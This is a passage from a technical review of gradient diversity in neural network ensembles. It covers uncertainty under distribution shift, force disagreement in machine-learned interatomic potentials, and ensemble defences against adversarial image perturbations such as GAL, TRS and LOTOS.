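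For a linear model whose trainable weights start at zero, the result is the same as in Young's example, with the random prior weights in place of the starting weights. Random priors therefore also produce different input gradients, but only in directions that the data do not determine. If the random weights follow the Bayesian prior and the labels have no noise, the ensemble variance matches the posterior variance. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that members collapse to the same function.

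One study used random priors in ensembles of 100 small output networks on a shared language model with two billion parameters, which added only 0.03% to the model's size. Full gradient repulsion for that many members would require far more computation.

Their one direct comparison showed no meaningful difference between random priors and repulsion. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection on tissue images from new hospitals, the gradient penalty reached 73.6% and the random-prior ensemble 71.5%, but both figures varied by more than three percentage points. The random-prior ensemble rose to 75.2% when Lee and colleagues used a few labelled images from the new hospital to give more weight to the members that did best on them.

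## Evidence under distribution shift

LIT and FoRDE train ensemble members to have different input gradients on the training data. Whether the members then also predict differently on shifted data has to be tested, and most of the evidence comes from the papers that introduced the two methods, with LIT experiments from 2019 and FoRDE experiments from 2023.

### Gradient distance and disagreement on corrupted images

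The most direct test is the CIFAR-100 comparison in an appendix to the FoRDE paper. Trinh and colleagues trained ensembles of ResNet-18 networks with five random seeds and averaged the gradient distance and the mutual information at each corruption severity. Both quantities rose with severity in both kinds of ensemble, and FoRDE's were higher throughout. The team concluded that there "could be a connection" between gradient diversity and functional diversity.

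The joint rise with severity is weak evidence of a link between distance and mutual information, because corruption could raise each separately. Suppose that at severity 1, four images have distances of 0.8 or 0.9 and mutual information of 0.1 or 0.2, in every combination. At severity 5, the distances are 1.0 or 1.1 and the mutual information is 0.5 or 0.6, again in every combination. The average distance rises from 0.85 to 1.05, and the average mutual information rises from 0.15 to 0.55. Yet among images of the same severity, distance does not help predict mutual information. Trinh and colleagues report averages for each severity but no correlation across individual images.

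Disagreement may also cause the gradient distance. As in the earlier example of the cat picture, members that rank different classes second can have different log-probability gradients for that reason alone. Corrupted images leave more probability for wrong classes, so members have more room to differ in this way. (This objection does not apply if the appendix used logit gradients, which the paper leaves unclear.)

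The gap between FoRDE and the plain ensemble at a fixed severity is better evidence, because the images are the same and only the training differs. The repulsion therefore probably raised both quantities. But this is only one comparison, and FoRDE's main version also changes which directions in the data the members rely on. A cleaner test would measure the gradients at training images and the disagreement at corrupted copies of those images, since the argument is about what gradients at the training data imply elsewhere.

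Even a clean result would leave the second step of the argument open, because the appendix does not compare the mutual information with the ensemble's errors. Disagreement rises under shift, as it should, but it also rises in the plain ensemble. Theory offers little help, since Gillis and Trappenberg list the relation between ensemble diversity and calibration under shift as an open problem and note that current measures of diversity are largely empirical.

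### Accuracy with and without preferred directions

If differences between members' gradients were enough to improve accuracy on corrupted images, every method that increases those differences should beat the plain ensemble. Trinh and colleagues tested several such methods, with ten members per ensemble. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all corruption types and severities. TinyImageNet-C contains corrupted images from 200 classes.

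| Ensemble | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep ensemble | 78.1 | 54.3 | 31.8 |
| LIT | 78.2 | 54.4 | 31.2 |
| FoRDE, equal lengthscales | 78.0 | 54.1 | – |
| FoRDE, mixed lengthscales | 79.1 | 55.3 | – |
| FoRDE, principal-component lengthscales | 80.5 | 56.1 | 32.2 |

LIT and FoRDE with equal lengthscales treat every direction in pixel space alike, and neither did noticeably better than the plain ensemble. FoRDE did better only when it concentrated the repulsion on the directions in which the training images vary most. NLL on CIFAR-10-C followed the same pattern, at 0.78 for both the plain ensemble and LIT, 0.80 for FoRDE with equal lengthscales, and 0.71 for FoRDE with principal-component lengthscales.

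Trinh and colleagues also trained FoRDE with six mixtures of lengthscales, moving gradually from equal lengthscales to ones based purely on principal components. As the principal-component share increased, accuracy on corrupted images rose and accuracy on clean images fell slightly. All six versions used repulsion, so the improvement on corrupted images came from changing the directions in which the repulsion acted.

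The likely reason is that corruptions do more damage in low-variance directions. Pixel noise with a variance of 1 in every direction is 1% of the images' variance where that variance is 100, but equals it where the images' variance is 1. Trinh and colleagues suspect that equal lengthscales lead members to use the fragile features in these low-variance directions. This would also explain why the equal-lengthscale version did well on clean images. Its NLL on CIFAR-10 was the lowest of all at 0.113, compared with 0.117 for the plain ensemble and 0.125 for the principal-component version.

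This evidence is incomplete because the tables do not give each method's gradient distance. Separately trained image networks can already have nearly orthogonal gradients, which would have left LIT's penalty little to reduce. In that case, LIT's failure to improve accuracy would reflect how little the penalty changed, and the value of gradient diversity would remain untested.

The EmpCov prior roughly separates the effect of preferring high-variance directions from the effect of repulsion. Its covariance over the first-layer weights follows that of the training images, so each member favours high-variance directions without any comparison between members. It raised the plain ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 78.1% to 78.7%, a quarter of FoRDE's 2.4-point gain. Trinh and colleagues attribute the rest of FoRDE's gain to members learning complementary patterns.

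That is possible, but the comparison does not establish it. The prior acts only on the first layer, and Trinh and colleagues point out that ordinary weight decay already discourages reliance on low-variance directions. FoRDE may simply apply a stronger version of the same preference. Some results for individual corruptions fit this explanation and others do not. Both methods improved on the plain ensemble for most of the 19 types, and both did worse than it on images with altered contrast. On the five kinds of blur, however, the prior reduced accuracy and FoRDE increased it. The decisive control would be an ensemble trained without repulsion whose members each favour high-variance directions as strongly as FoRDE's do.

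The gain is useful whatever its cause. In a test with a different architecture, WideResNet, ten FoRDE members had an NLL on corrupted images at least as good as that of 30 ordinary members, though FoRDE was slightly worse on clean images. The two ensembles would take about equally long to train, but the FoRDE ensemble would need less computation per prediction.

### Toy problems and pretrained features

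Trinh and colleagues also trained ensembles of 16 small networks on two toy problems. In a regression problem with one input feature, FoRDE's predictions were more spread out than those of the other ensembles in regions away from the training data. In a classification problem with two features, only FoRDE had high entropy in every region outside the data, as a Gaussian process usually does.

The classification problem is the more informative of the two, because the other problem's gradient has a single component, which can only be 1 or −1 after rescaling to length 1. It is also an easy case for gradient diversity, because 16 members can disagree in every direction when there are only two features, while ten members cannot do so on CIFAR images. The measure was total entropy, which includes more than the disagreement between members.

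In the last FoRDE experiment, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k converted each image into a list of features, and ensembles of ten small networks learned to classify the images from those features. FoRDE had better accuracy, NLL and ECE than the competing ensembles on the clean test sets, on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and on CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but a natural distribution shift. Its mutual information was also higher on images from unfamiliar datasets.

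The gradients in this experiment are derivatives with respect to the pretrained features, and they can be far apart even when the corresponding pixel gradients are close. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, a member with feature gradient $g$ has pixel gradient $J^\top g$. For example, if the features are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 1.1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are pixels, and each of two members uses a different feature, their feature gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), at a cosine distance of 1, but their pixel gradients are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), at a cosine distance of about 0.001.

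It may still be better to compare members in feature space than in pixel space, since a pretrained network discards much of the pixel variation that is irrelevant to the classes. But all ten members take their features from the same transformer, so a corruption that distorts those features can cause errors in all of them at once. CINIC-10 is a mild test of this risk because most of its images come from ImageNet, and the transformer was trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

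### Training on the inner half of the data

Ross and colleagues tested LIT under a distribution shift they built from ordinary tabular datasets. They standardised the features, trained on the half of the examples closest to the origin, and tested on examples from the outer half. They compared LIT with random restarts, which is a plain deep ensemble. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table also gives the correlation between members' errors on the test examples.

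| Dataset | AUC, plain | AUC, LIT | Error correlation, plain | Error correlation, LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ionosphere (radar returns) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SPECTF (heart scans) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity (price changes) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

LIT lowered the average squared cosine between input gradients from between 0.8 and 1 in the plain ensembles to about 0 on all five datasets, and the error correlation fell sharply on each. This is the best evidence that members with different gradients at the training data predict differently away from it, which is the first step of the argument. The effect is clearest in the mushroom data, where the error correlation of LIT members was 0.3 under distribution shift but 0.9 on randomly held-out mushrooms.

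Less correlated errors help an ensemble because they partly cancel in the average. If $M$ members have errors with mean zero, the same variance $v$ and a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

For five members, this is $v$ when $\rho = 1$, $0.6v$ when $\rho = 0.5$ and $0.36v$ when $\rho = 0.2$. The benefit can disappear if the members become worse. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members whose error variance is two-thirds higher than $v$ is no better than using one member with variance $v$. Something like this may have happened on the sonar data, where the errors became much less correlated but the AUC stayed the same.

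The large gains on the mushroom and ionosphere data may partly reflect how Ross and colleagues tuned the methods. They chose the ensemble size and penalty strength on validation examples that also came from the outer half, so the selection already used shifted data. They chose among 80 combinations for LIT but only five for the plain ensemble. Tuning cannot explain the whole difference, because negative correlation learning was tuned over the same 80 combinations and reached only 0.90 on the ionosphere data. In practice, examples from the shifted distribution are often unavailable, and one would have to choose the penalty strength without them.

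The shift is also milder than it sounds, since the outer half of a dataset still contains real examples of the same kind. The test evaluates the ensemble's averaged prediction, and Ross and colleagues did not examine whether the members disagreed most on the examples it got wrong. Their results therefore support using LIT for accuracy under shift more than for estimating uncertainty.

### Different gradients and similar errors

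In the experiments on predicting hospital deaths, the effect depended on the amount of training data. With 1,000 training examples, LIT reached an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.684 for the plain ensemble, 0.690 for bagging and 0.697 for negative correlation learning. The error correlation was 0.1 for LIT and 0.8 for the plain ensemble. The test patients came from the same population as the training patients, so these experiments test performance with scarce data rather than under distribution shift.

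Ross and colleagues suggest a partial explanation for why LIT did better. The gradients of individual LIT members differed considerably, but their average was distributed across patients much like the gradients of a network trained on the full dataset. The members seem to have erred in different directions, with a sensible average.

With more than a million hospital visits, the advantage disappeared. LIT and the plain ensemble both had an AUC of 0.750, slightly below the 0.753 of negative correlation learning. LIT still made the gradients much less similar, with an average squared cosine of 0.3 compared with 0.9 for the plain ensemble, but its error correlation was 0.8. The result was similar on a random split of the electricity data, where the squared cosine fell from 1 to 0.3 but the error correlation fell only from 1 to 0.9.

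With the randomly split mushroom data, that makes three cases in which members had clearly different gradients but made largely the same mistakes. In all three, the test examples resembled the training examples, so the training data had fixed the members' predictions on them, and the gradients differed mainly in directions that had little effect on those predictions. This fits the argument for gradient diversity, under which members should disagree only away from the training data. But it also means that a large gradient distance cannot replace measuring how much the predictions differ on the inputs of interest.

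It also explains the missing gain, since averaging can do little when members share most of their errors. LIT selected three members for the full hospital data, and by the formula above, averaging three members with an error correlation of 0.8 reduces the error variance by only 13%.

### Forces as input gradients

In one field, researchers routinely use disagreement between input gradients as a sign of uncertainty. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, and simulations use it to work out how the atoms move. As *Flexible uncertainty calibration for machine-learned interatomic potentials* sets out, the predicted force on atom $i$ is usually the negative gradient of the predicted energy $E$ with respect to that atom's position $r_i$:

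$$F_i = -\nabla_{r_i} E$$

Taken together, the forces on all the atoms are therefore the negative of the model's input gradient, so ensemble members that predict different forces have different input gradients. The usual uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation or variance of the forces across members. Unlike cosine distance, it also reflects differences in magnitude.

Unlike in image classification, the training loss here includes the error of the input gradients, because quantum-mechanical calculations supply the correct forces for the training structures. A box of 64 water molecules provides 576 force components but only one energy. Training thus pulls the members' gradients together on the training data, whereas LIT and FoRDE push them apart. Force disagreement can show whether disagreement between gradients on unfamiliar inputs reveals an error in those gradients, but not whether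 different gradients at the training data lead to different predictions elsewhere.

*Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (Beck, Simko and colleagues, 2025) compared eight networks trained separately on random subsets of the data, which is close to a deep ensemble, with a single network that has eight output modules. The training loss gave force errors 100 times the weight of energy errors. In one test, the training structures came from simulations of a drug-like molecule at 300 kelvin and the test structures from 1,200 kelvin, where the molecule takes on many more shapes. Both kinds of ensemble disagreed more about the forces on atoms where the error was larger, and no atom had both a high error and low disagreement.

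The size of the disagreement was less reliable than the ranking. Beck and colleagues had to multiply it by a factor fitted to validation data, and this factor differed between the types of ensemble. Disagreement about energy was also a much poorer guide. Its correlation with the energy error was only 0.37 for the separate networks on a set of ten organic molecules. This may be partly because the total energy sums contributions from every atom, which makes its errors more variable, and because each structure provides only one energy for calibration.

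Two of their other tests show how force disagreement can fail under shift. When they left one molecule out of the training data, disagreement still rose with error overall but was noticeably low for some of its atoms. These atoms had surroundings similar to those in the training data, so the ensemble members made similar predictions. When they tested a general-purpose model on structures from another database, some predictions had low disagreement and high error. Beck and colleagues also excluded force components for which the original model's error was above 5 eV/Å (electronvolts per ångström, a unit of force), since a few of these would have dominated the correlation. The excluded components were a tiny fraction of the data, but it is most important for an uncertainty estimate to flag errors this large.

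More varied members can give higher correlations. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, combined eleven existing potentials with different architectures and gave the more accurate ones more weight. The rank correlation between force disagreement and force error was 0.87 on a test set of more than a million structures. On further datasets, it was 0.92 for metals and alloys, 0.88 for inorganic compounds and 0.82 for other materials, but it was weaker for pure carbon.

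The members of this ensemble differ in architecture and training data, and some output forces directly instead of differentiating an energy, so it is not a deep ensemble. Errors on the main test set also spanned about five orders of magnitude, so an uncertainty estimate can reach a high rank correlation by only separating easy structures from very hard ones.

### Where force and energy disagreement mislead

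Studies differ on whether ensemble disagreement about forces underestimates or overestimates the true error. Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, formed ensembles from the ten best networks of a large search over training settings. The spread of their force predictions tended to underestimate the true error for all six elements in one benchmark. Of the methods tested on a carbon dataset with 17 very unevenly represented structure types, the ensemble had the best-calibrated force uncertainty for all but the two most common types. This is promising for unfamiliar structures, although all 17 types were in the training data.

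In contrast, *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) reports that all its models, including a deep ensemble, were underconfident about forces. Its training loss also models the covariance of the force components, so the reported uncertainty may include predicted noise as well as disagreement. Neither result can safely be assumed to hold for another model without checking that model's uncertainty against known errors.

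Using one number to represent the uncertainty of a whole structure can also hide a shift. Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026), in *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?*, compared perfect crystals of a nickel–aluminium compound with crystals that lacked an atom. They trained the ensembles on perfect crystals, so the missing atom was the shift. The average force variance over all atoms no longer revealed the defect in large crystals, because the few affected atoms hardly changed the average. The maximum also failed in large crystals, because it stayed about the same for defective crystals of any size but grew with the size of perfect ones until the two overlapped.

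Lortaraprasert and colleagues suggest that this growth occurs by chance, because larger crystals have more atoms that could produce an extreme value. If each atom independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding a threshold, a crystal of 100 atoms contains such an atom about 10% of the time, and a crystal of 1,000 atoms about 63% of the time. The flagged atoms did have unusual surroundings and large force errors, so the disagreement was informative about individual atoms, but a fixed threshold failed for structures of different sizes.

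They then added the flagged kind of structure to the training data, which should have lowered disagreement if it measured uncertainty that more data can remove. Training on perfect crystals of 500 atoms lowered the maximum variance for perfect crystals by only about 0.0001 (eV/Å)². Training on small crystals with a missing atom lowered the maximum for defective crystals by about 0.01 (eV/Å)², a hundred times as much. A possible explanation is that the loss averages over all atoms, so the network can fit a few unusual atoms badly without raising the loss much. High disagreement can therefore indicate a real error that adding similar examples barely reduces under the usual training.

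The most worrying results concern structures far from the training data. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks on several forms of carbon. In one type of ensemble, as in a deep ensemble, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The other three types used resampled data, dropout or snapshots from a single training run. On test structures similar to the training data, uncertainty generally correlated weakly with error, except in the ensembles that used resampled data.

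Kurniawan and colleagues then stretched and compressed the crystals in steps and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical calculations. At first, the members' disagreement about the energy rose more slowly than the error. Under stronger deformation, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four types of ensemble, and for diamond most of the correct energies lay outside the predicted range. Networks with a different architecture were also overconfident, and in some cases their disagreement levelled off too. The first architecture's bounded activation function could explain part of the effect, but its units were also saturated near the training data, where the problem did not arise.

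Differences between the members' gradients are compatible with this fall in disagreement. Let $E_m(a)$ be the energy that member $m$ predicts at a crystal spacing of $a$. The variance among the members then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathrm{Var}_m[E_m] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_m\left[E_m,\ \frac{dE_m}{da}\right]$$

As the crystal stretches, disagreement falls whenever the members that predict higher energies tend to have lower slopes, however widely those slopes differ.

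## Gradient diversity and adversarial attacks

Stretching a crystal moves an input far from the training data in a direction the experimenter picks in advance. An adversarial attack instead changes the input slightly, in a direction that makes the model get it wrong. The result, called an adversarial example, still looks the same to a person.

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change computed against one network also fools others. If one change fools every member of an ensemble, the members share a weakness. Transfer between members therefore tests functional diversity at a small but finite distance from the data. For example, changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7.

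### The argument for misaligned loss gradients

An attacker knows the model's weights in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. Black-box attackers therefore often attack a substitute network and rely on the attack transferring to the target model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) proposed a defence against black-box attacks.

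Many attacks follow the loss gradient, the direction in which a small step raises the loss fastest. The more closely two members' loss gradients align, the more likely a step that raises one member's loss is to raise the other's. Kariyappa and Qureshi reason that an attack must fool several members to fool the ensemble, so misaligned gradients should make the ensemble harder to attack.

They measure alignment by coherence, the largest cosine between the loss gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ of any two members:

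$$\text{coherence} = \max_{a<b}\ \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The maximum depends on only one pair at a time, which makes it slow to minimise by gradient descent. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is a smooth substitute:

$$\text{GAL} = \ln \sum_{a<b} e^{\cos(g_a,\, g_b)}$$

Suppose three members have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0 and 0. Their coherence is 0.9 and their GAL is 1.50. If all three cosines were 0.3, their average would be the same, but the coherence would be 0.3 and the GAL 1.40. GAL therefore penalises one very similar pair more than the average cosine would. The training loss is the members' average classification loss plus 0.5 times GAL.

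Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them using a separately trained substitute ensemble with the same architectures. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks, for two limits on how much each pixel value may change.

| Members | Training | Clean images | Change up to 0.03 | Change up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks | Plain | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
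| Small convolutional networks | GAL | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-20 | Plain | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-20 | GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Mixed architectures | Plain | 89.7% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Mixed architectures | GAL | 88.2% | 42.4% | 7.1% |

GAL helped greatly against the smaller changes and much less against the larger ones, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 4.9 percentage points. Training on adversarial examples worked better than GAL. ResNet-20 ensembles trained this way had accuracies of 65.9% and 30.5% under attack, and combining the two methods raised these figures to 71.3% and 46.3%.

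Some of the gain may instead come from the noisy images that Kariyappa and Qureshi added to the training data of the GAL ensembles. They do not mention doing the same for the plain ensembles.

### Attacks that transfer between orthogonal gradients

Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, calculate how many directions harm all members at once, assuming that each member is roughly linear near the input. For two members whose gradients form an angle $\varphi$, the share of such directions is

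$$\frac{\pi - \varphi}{2\pi}$$

To a first-order approximation, the share of perturbation directions that increase the loss of both members in a two-member ensemble is a half if their gradients are parallel, a quarter if they are orthogonal and zero if they are opposite. For $M$ members with mutually orthogonal gradients, the share that increases every member's loss is $1/2^M$, or less than 0.1% for ten members.

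But an attacker chooses the direction deliberately. A step along the sum of ten orthogonal gradients moves all ten outputs together, each by about a third of the most that a step of the same size could move it.

Adam and Speciel also question what a pairwise cosine penalty adds in a large ensemble. As the ensemble grows, the best arrangement of its members' gradients approaches orthogonality, and Adam and Speciel expect independently trained networks to have roughly orthogonal gradients anyway. According to *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020), however, networks with the same architecture can have highly correlated gradients. The paper also reports that attacks transfer less between such networks as their gradients become less similar.

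*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained eight pairs of small networks on handwritten digits to have orthogonal input gradients, and eight pairs to have parallel ones. The median transfer rate of adversarial examples was about 17% for the orthogonal pairs and 92% for the parallel pairs. This is good evidence that gradient similarity affects transfer, but the gradients of ordinary pairs are not parallel, so a defence that makes them orthogonal would reduce transfer by less than the difference between these figures.

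The photograph classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested already had almost orthogonal gradients, yet large attacks transferred between them. When an attack changed pixel values by only about 1.2 to 1.6 on a scale of 255, the targeted network misclassified every image, but the other networks kept 84% to 100% accuracy. With changes of about 23, the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. Near-orthogonal gradients seem to have coincided with different behavior only very close to the image, where a gradient describes the network well.

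A gradient is also only one of many directions in which changing an input can fool a network. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) searched for mutually orthogonal directions of this kind. In one experiment, it found 44 per input on average, of which 25 also fooled a second network. Comparing only one gradient per ensemble member can miss most of these shared directions.

### Why smoothness matters

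*TRS* (2021), by Yang and colleagues, explains how ensemble members with orthogonal gradients can still share weaknesses. The members' decision boundaries may zigzag, crossing at right angles almost everywhere while staying close together.

To see this in numbers, let $t$ be a zigzag function whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 and whose value stays between −0.001 and 0.001. Two members have the scores

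$$f = x_1 + t(x_2), \qquad g = x_1 - t(x_2)$$

The two scores have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), or the reverse, so their gradients are orthogonal everywhere except at the corners of the zigzag. Yet the scores never differ by more than 0.002, and lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers both by 0.1.

Smoothness rules this out. A model is $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. When $\beta$ is small, the gradient at an image also approximates the gradient some distance away. The zigzag example is not $\beta$-smooth for any finite $\beta$, because its gradient jumps at each corner.

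Yang and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Let $T$ be the probability that both models classify an image correctly, and that an attack on the first makes both choose the attacker's target class. Let $\underline{S}$ and $\overline{S}$ be the smallest and largest cosines between their loss gradients over all inputs and labels. The lower bound has the form

$$T \ \ge\ C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$$

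where $C$ and $k$ depend on the models' error rates and smoothness and on the attack's size and success. If the gradients are similar everywhere, an effective attack must therefore transfer fairly often. The guarantee weakens as the models become less smooth. The upper bound is

$$T \ \le\ \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

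Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the target class on a clean input, $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack, and $B$ is the greatest length of a loss gradient. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive. So transfer is rare if the models are accurate and their gradients are short, dissimilar and slow to change.

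Suppose $\xi_F = \xi_G = 0.1$, $\ell_{\min} = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$:

| Gradients | Greatest length $B$ | $\beta$ | Upper bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Orthogonal | 10 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Orthogonal | 10 | 30 | 0.52 |
| Orthogonal | 10 | 40 | none |
| Parallel | 5 | 0 | 0.07 |

Orthogonality lowers the bound, but a lack of smoothness soon removes it. In this example, halving the gradients' length changes the bound more than making them orthogonal. The bound uses the largest cosine over all inputs, so a low average cosine on a test set does not satisfy its condition.

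For linear models, which are perfectly smooth, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that how well an adversarial attack transfers from one model to another depends directly on how similar the models are.

### Separating similarity from smoothness

The training method in *TRS* adds two penalties for every pair of members. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between their loss gradients. GAL instead rewards opposite gradients, an approach Yang and colleagues reject because members with opposite gradients contradict each other. The second penalises the length of the gradients at the point near each training image where a search finds them longest. It is a proxy for smoothness, which is hard to control directly.

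Their ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, used white-box attacks that take 50 small steps. The table gives accuracy under attack for several limits on the change in each pixel value. It also includes *DVERGE* (2020), which trains each ensemble member on attacks against the others.

| Training | MNIST digits, 0.1 | MNIST digits, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 |
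|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 4.6% | 2.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Cosine penalty alone | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty and short gradients at the image | 76.2% | 47.9% | 17.1% | 1.2% |
| Cosine penalty and short gradients around the image (TRS) | 93.3% | 85.7% | 50.6% | 15.8% |
| DVERGE | 74.9% | 47.7% | 39.1% | 13.0% |

The cosine penalty alone gave almost no protection, although it looked effective against a weaker, single-step attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.02, training with it gave 56.1% accuracy under the single-step attack, compared with 44.2% for the full method, but 0.0% under the 50-step attack. One likely reason is that the gradient at the original image describes only the start of the path a multi-step attack follows.

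The table has no row for short gradients without the cosine penalty. Yang and colleagues report that, in further tests, the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more than the cosine penalty and both were needed. Because their smoothness penalty acts on gradient length, the experiment does not show whether slowly changing gradients or just short ones caused the effect.

White-box accuracy measures the robustness of the whole ensemble. Yang and colleagues also attacked one member at a time and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the others, which is closer to a test of functional diversity. Only TRS and DVERGE had low transfer between members, although GAL also penalises similar gradients.

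### A layer-wise alternative

In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) made ensemble members less sensitive to their inputs by capping how much each layer of a ResNet-18 can stretch its input. A lower cap made individual networks more robust but also made attacks transfer between them more often.

This apparent conflict with the upper bound in *TRS* arises because the two papers define transfer differently. Suppose two members classify 100 images correctly. An attack on the first member fools it on 90 images, and 45 of those altered images also fool the second. In a more robust pair, the attack fools the first member on only 20 images, and 16 of them also fool the second. Yang and colleagues use the joint rate, the share of all 100 images on which both members fail, which falls from 45% to 16%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use the conditional rate, the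 share of successful attacks on the first member that also fool the second, which rises from 50% to 80%. The joint rate is more relevant to safety, but the conditional rate better measures how much the members differ.

LOTOS tries to keep the cap and restore the differences. For matching layers of two members, with matrices $A$ and $B$, it finds the input direction $v_B$ that $B$ stretches most and penalises $A$ for responding to it:

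$$\max\left(0,\ \|A v_B\| - c\right)$$

The constant $c$ is the response that the method allows, and the same penalty applies with $A$ and $B$ exchanged. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone worked nearly as well as applying it to every convolutional layer.

The first layer matters so much because of its effect on input gradients. By the chain rule, a network's input gradient is $A^\top h$, where $A$ is its first layer and $h$ is the gradient with respect to that layer's output. If the first layers $A$ and $B$ of two members respond to entirely separate directions, then $AB^\top = 0$ and the members' input gradients are orthogonal at every input, not just the training images. LOTOS enforces only part of this condition, because it separates only the directions that the layers stretch most.

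Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues then varied the number of ResNet-18 members and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under black-box attacks:

| Training | One network | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Capped layers | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Capped layers with LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

An ensemble of nine plainly trained networks resisted the attacks hardly better than a single network, which suggests that networks with different starting weights share most of this weakness. Adding members did help when they were trained with LOTOS. In another comparison of three-member ensembles, the gain was smaller and came mostly from the cap. The results were 30.3% with plain training, 35.2% with the cap and 36.3% with LOTOS.

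### Newer tests

*DRIFT* (2025) trains a set of filters to have different input-output derivatives and different logits, and reports that attacks on one filter rarely fool the others. Because the filters are trained for both differences at once, the result does not show how much the different derivatives contributed.

*CEAR* (2026) diversifies ensemble members and smooths their decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, with input changes of up to 0.03, attacks on one member at a time succeeded across the ensemble 46% of the time, compared with 60% for an earlier ensemble method.

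*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness as the number of different attacks needed to fool a given fraction of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. A lower score means more shared weakness. For example, if four altered versions of an image together fool enough of 20 models, the score is 0.2.

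They compared three groups of digit classifiers. The networks in the first group differed only in their starting weights, much like the members of a deep ensemble. The second group also varied the training data and training settings, and the third varied the architecture as well. The third group scored substantially higher than the other two under small changes. It was also the most accurate, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% for the first group, so its members may also have been individually harder to fool.

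In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 networks from the varied group and trained them further on labels from a single teacher network. Fooling 85% of them then took far fewer different attacks. The networks had therefore come to share more weaknesses, even though the success rate against individual networks hardly changed.

### Stronger evaluation

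Many of the reported defences did poorly against stronger attacks. In *DVERGE*'s white-box tests, an ensemble of eight GAL members had 92.4% accuracy on clean images, 38.8% under the smallest perturbation and less than 1% under the third-smallest. The accuracy of the five-member DVERGE ensemble also fell to nearly zero as the perturbations grew.

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that standard attacks had overestimated the robustness of every ensemble defence it examined. Under its stronger attack, most of the defences had an accuracy at or near 0% with input changes of up to 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The paper attributes the earlier overestimates partly to gradient diversity. When members' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, so a standard attack gets a poor signal even though harmful changes exist.

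They also found that an ensemble can fail even when most of its members are right. If two members give the correct class a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.01, the average is 0.37. This weakens the premise that an attack must fool several members, because one very confident mistake can be enough.

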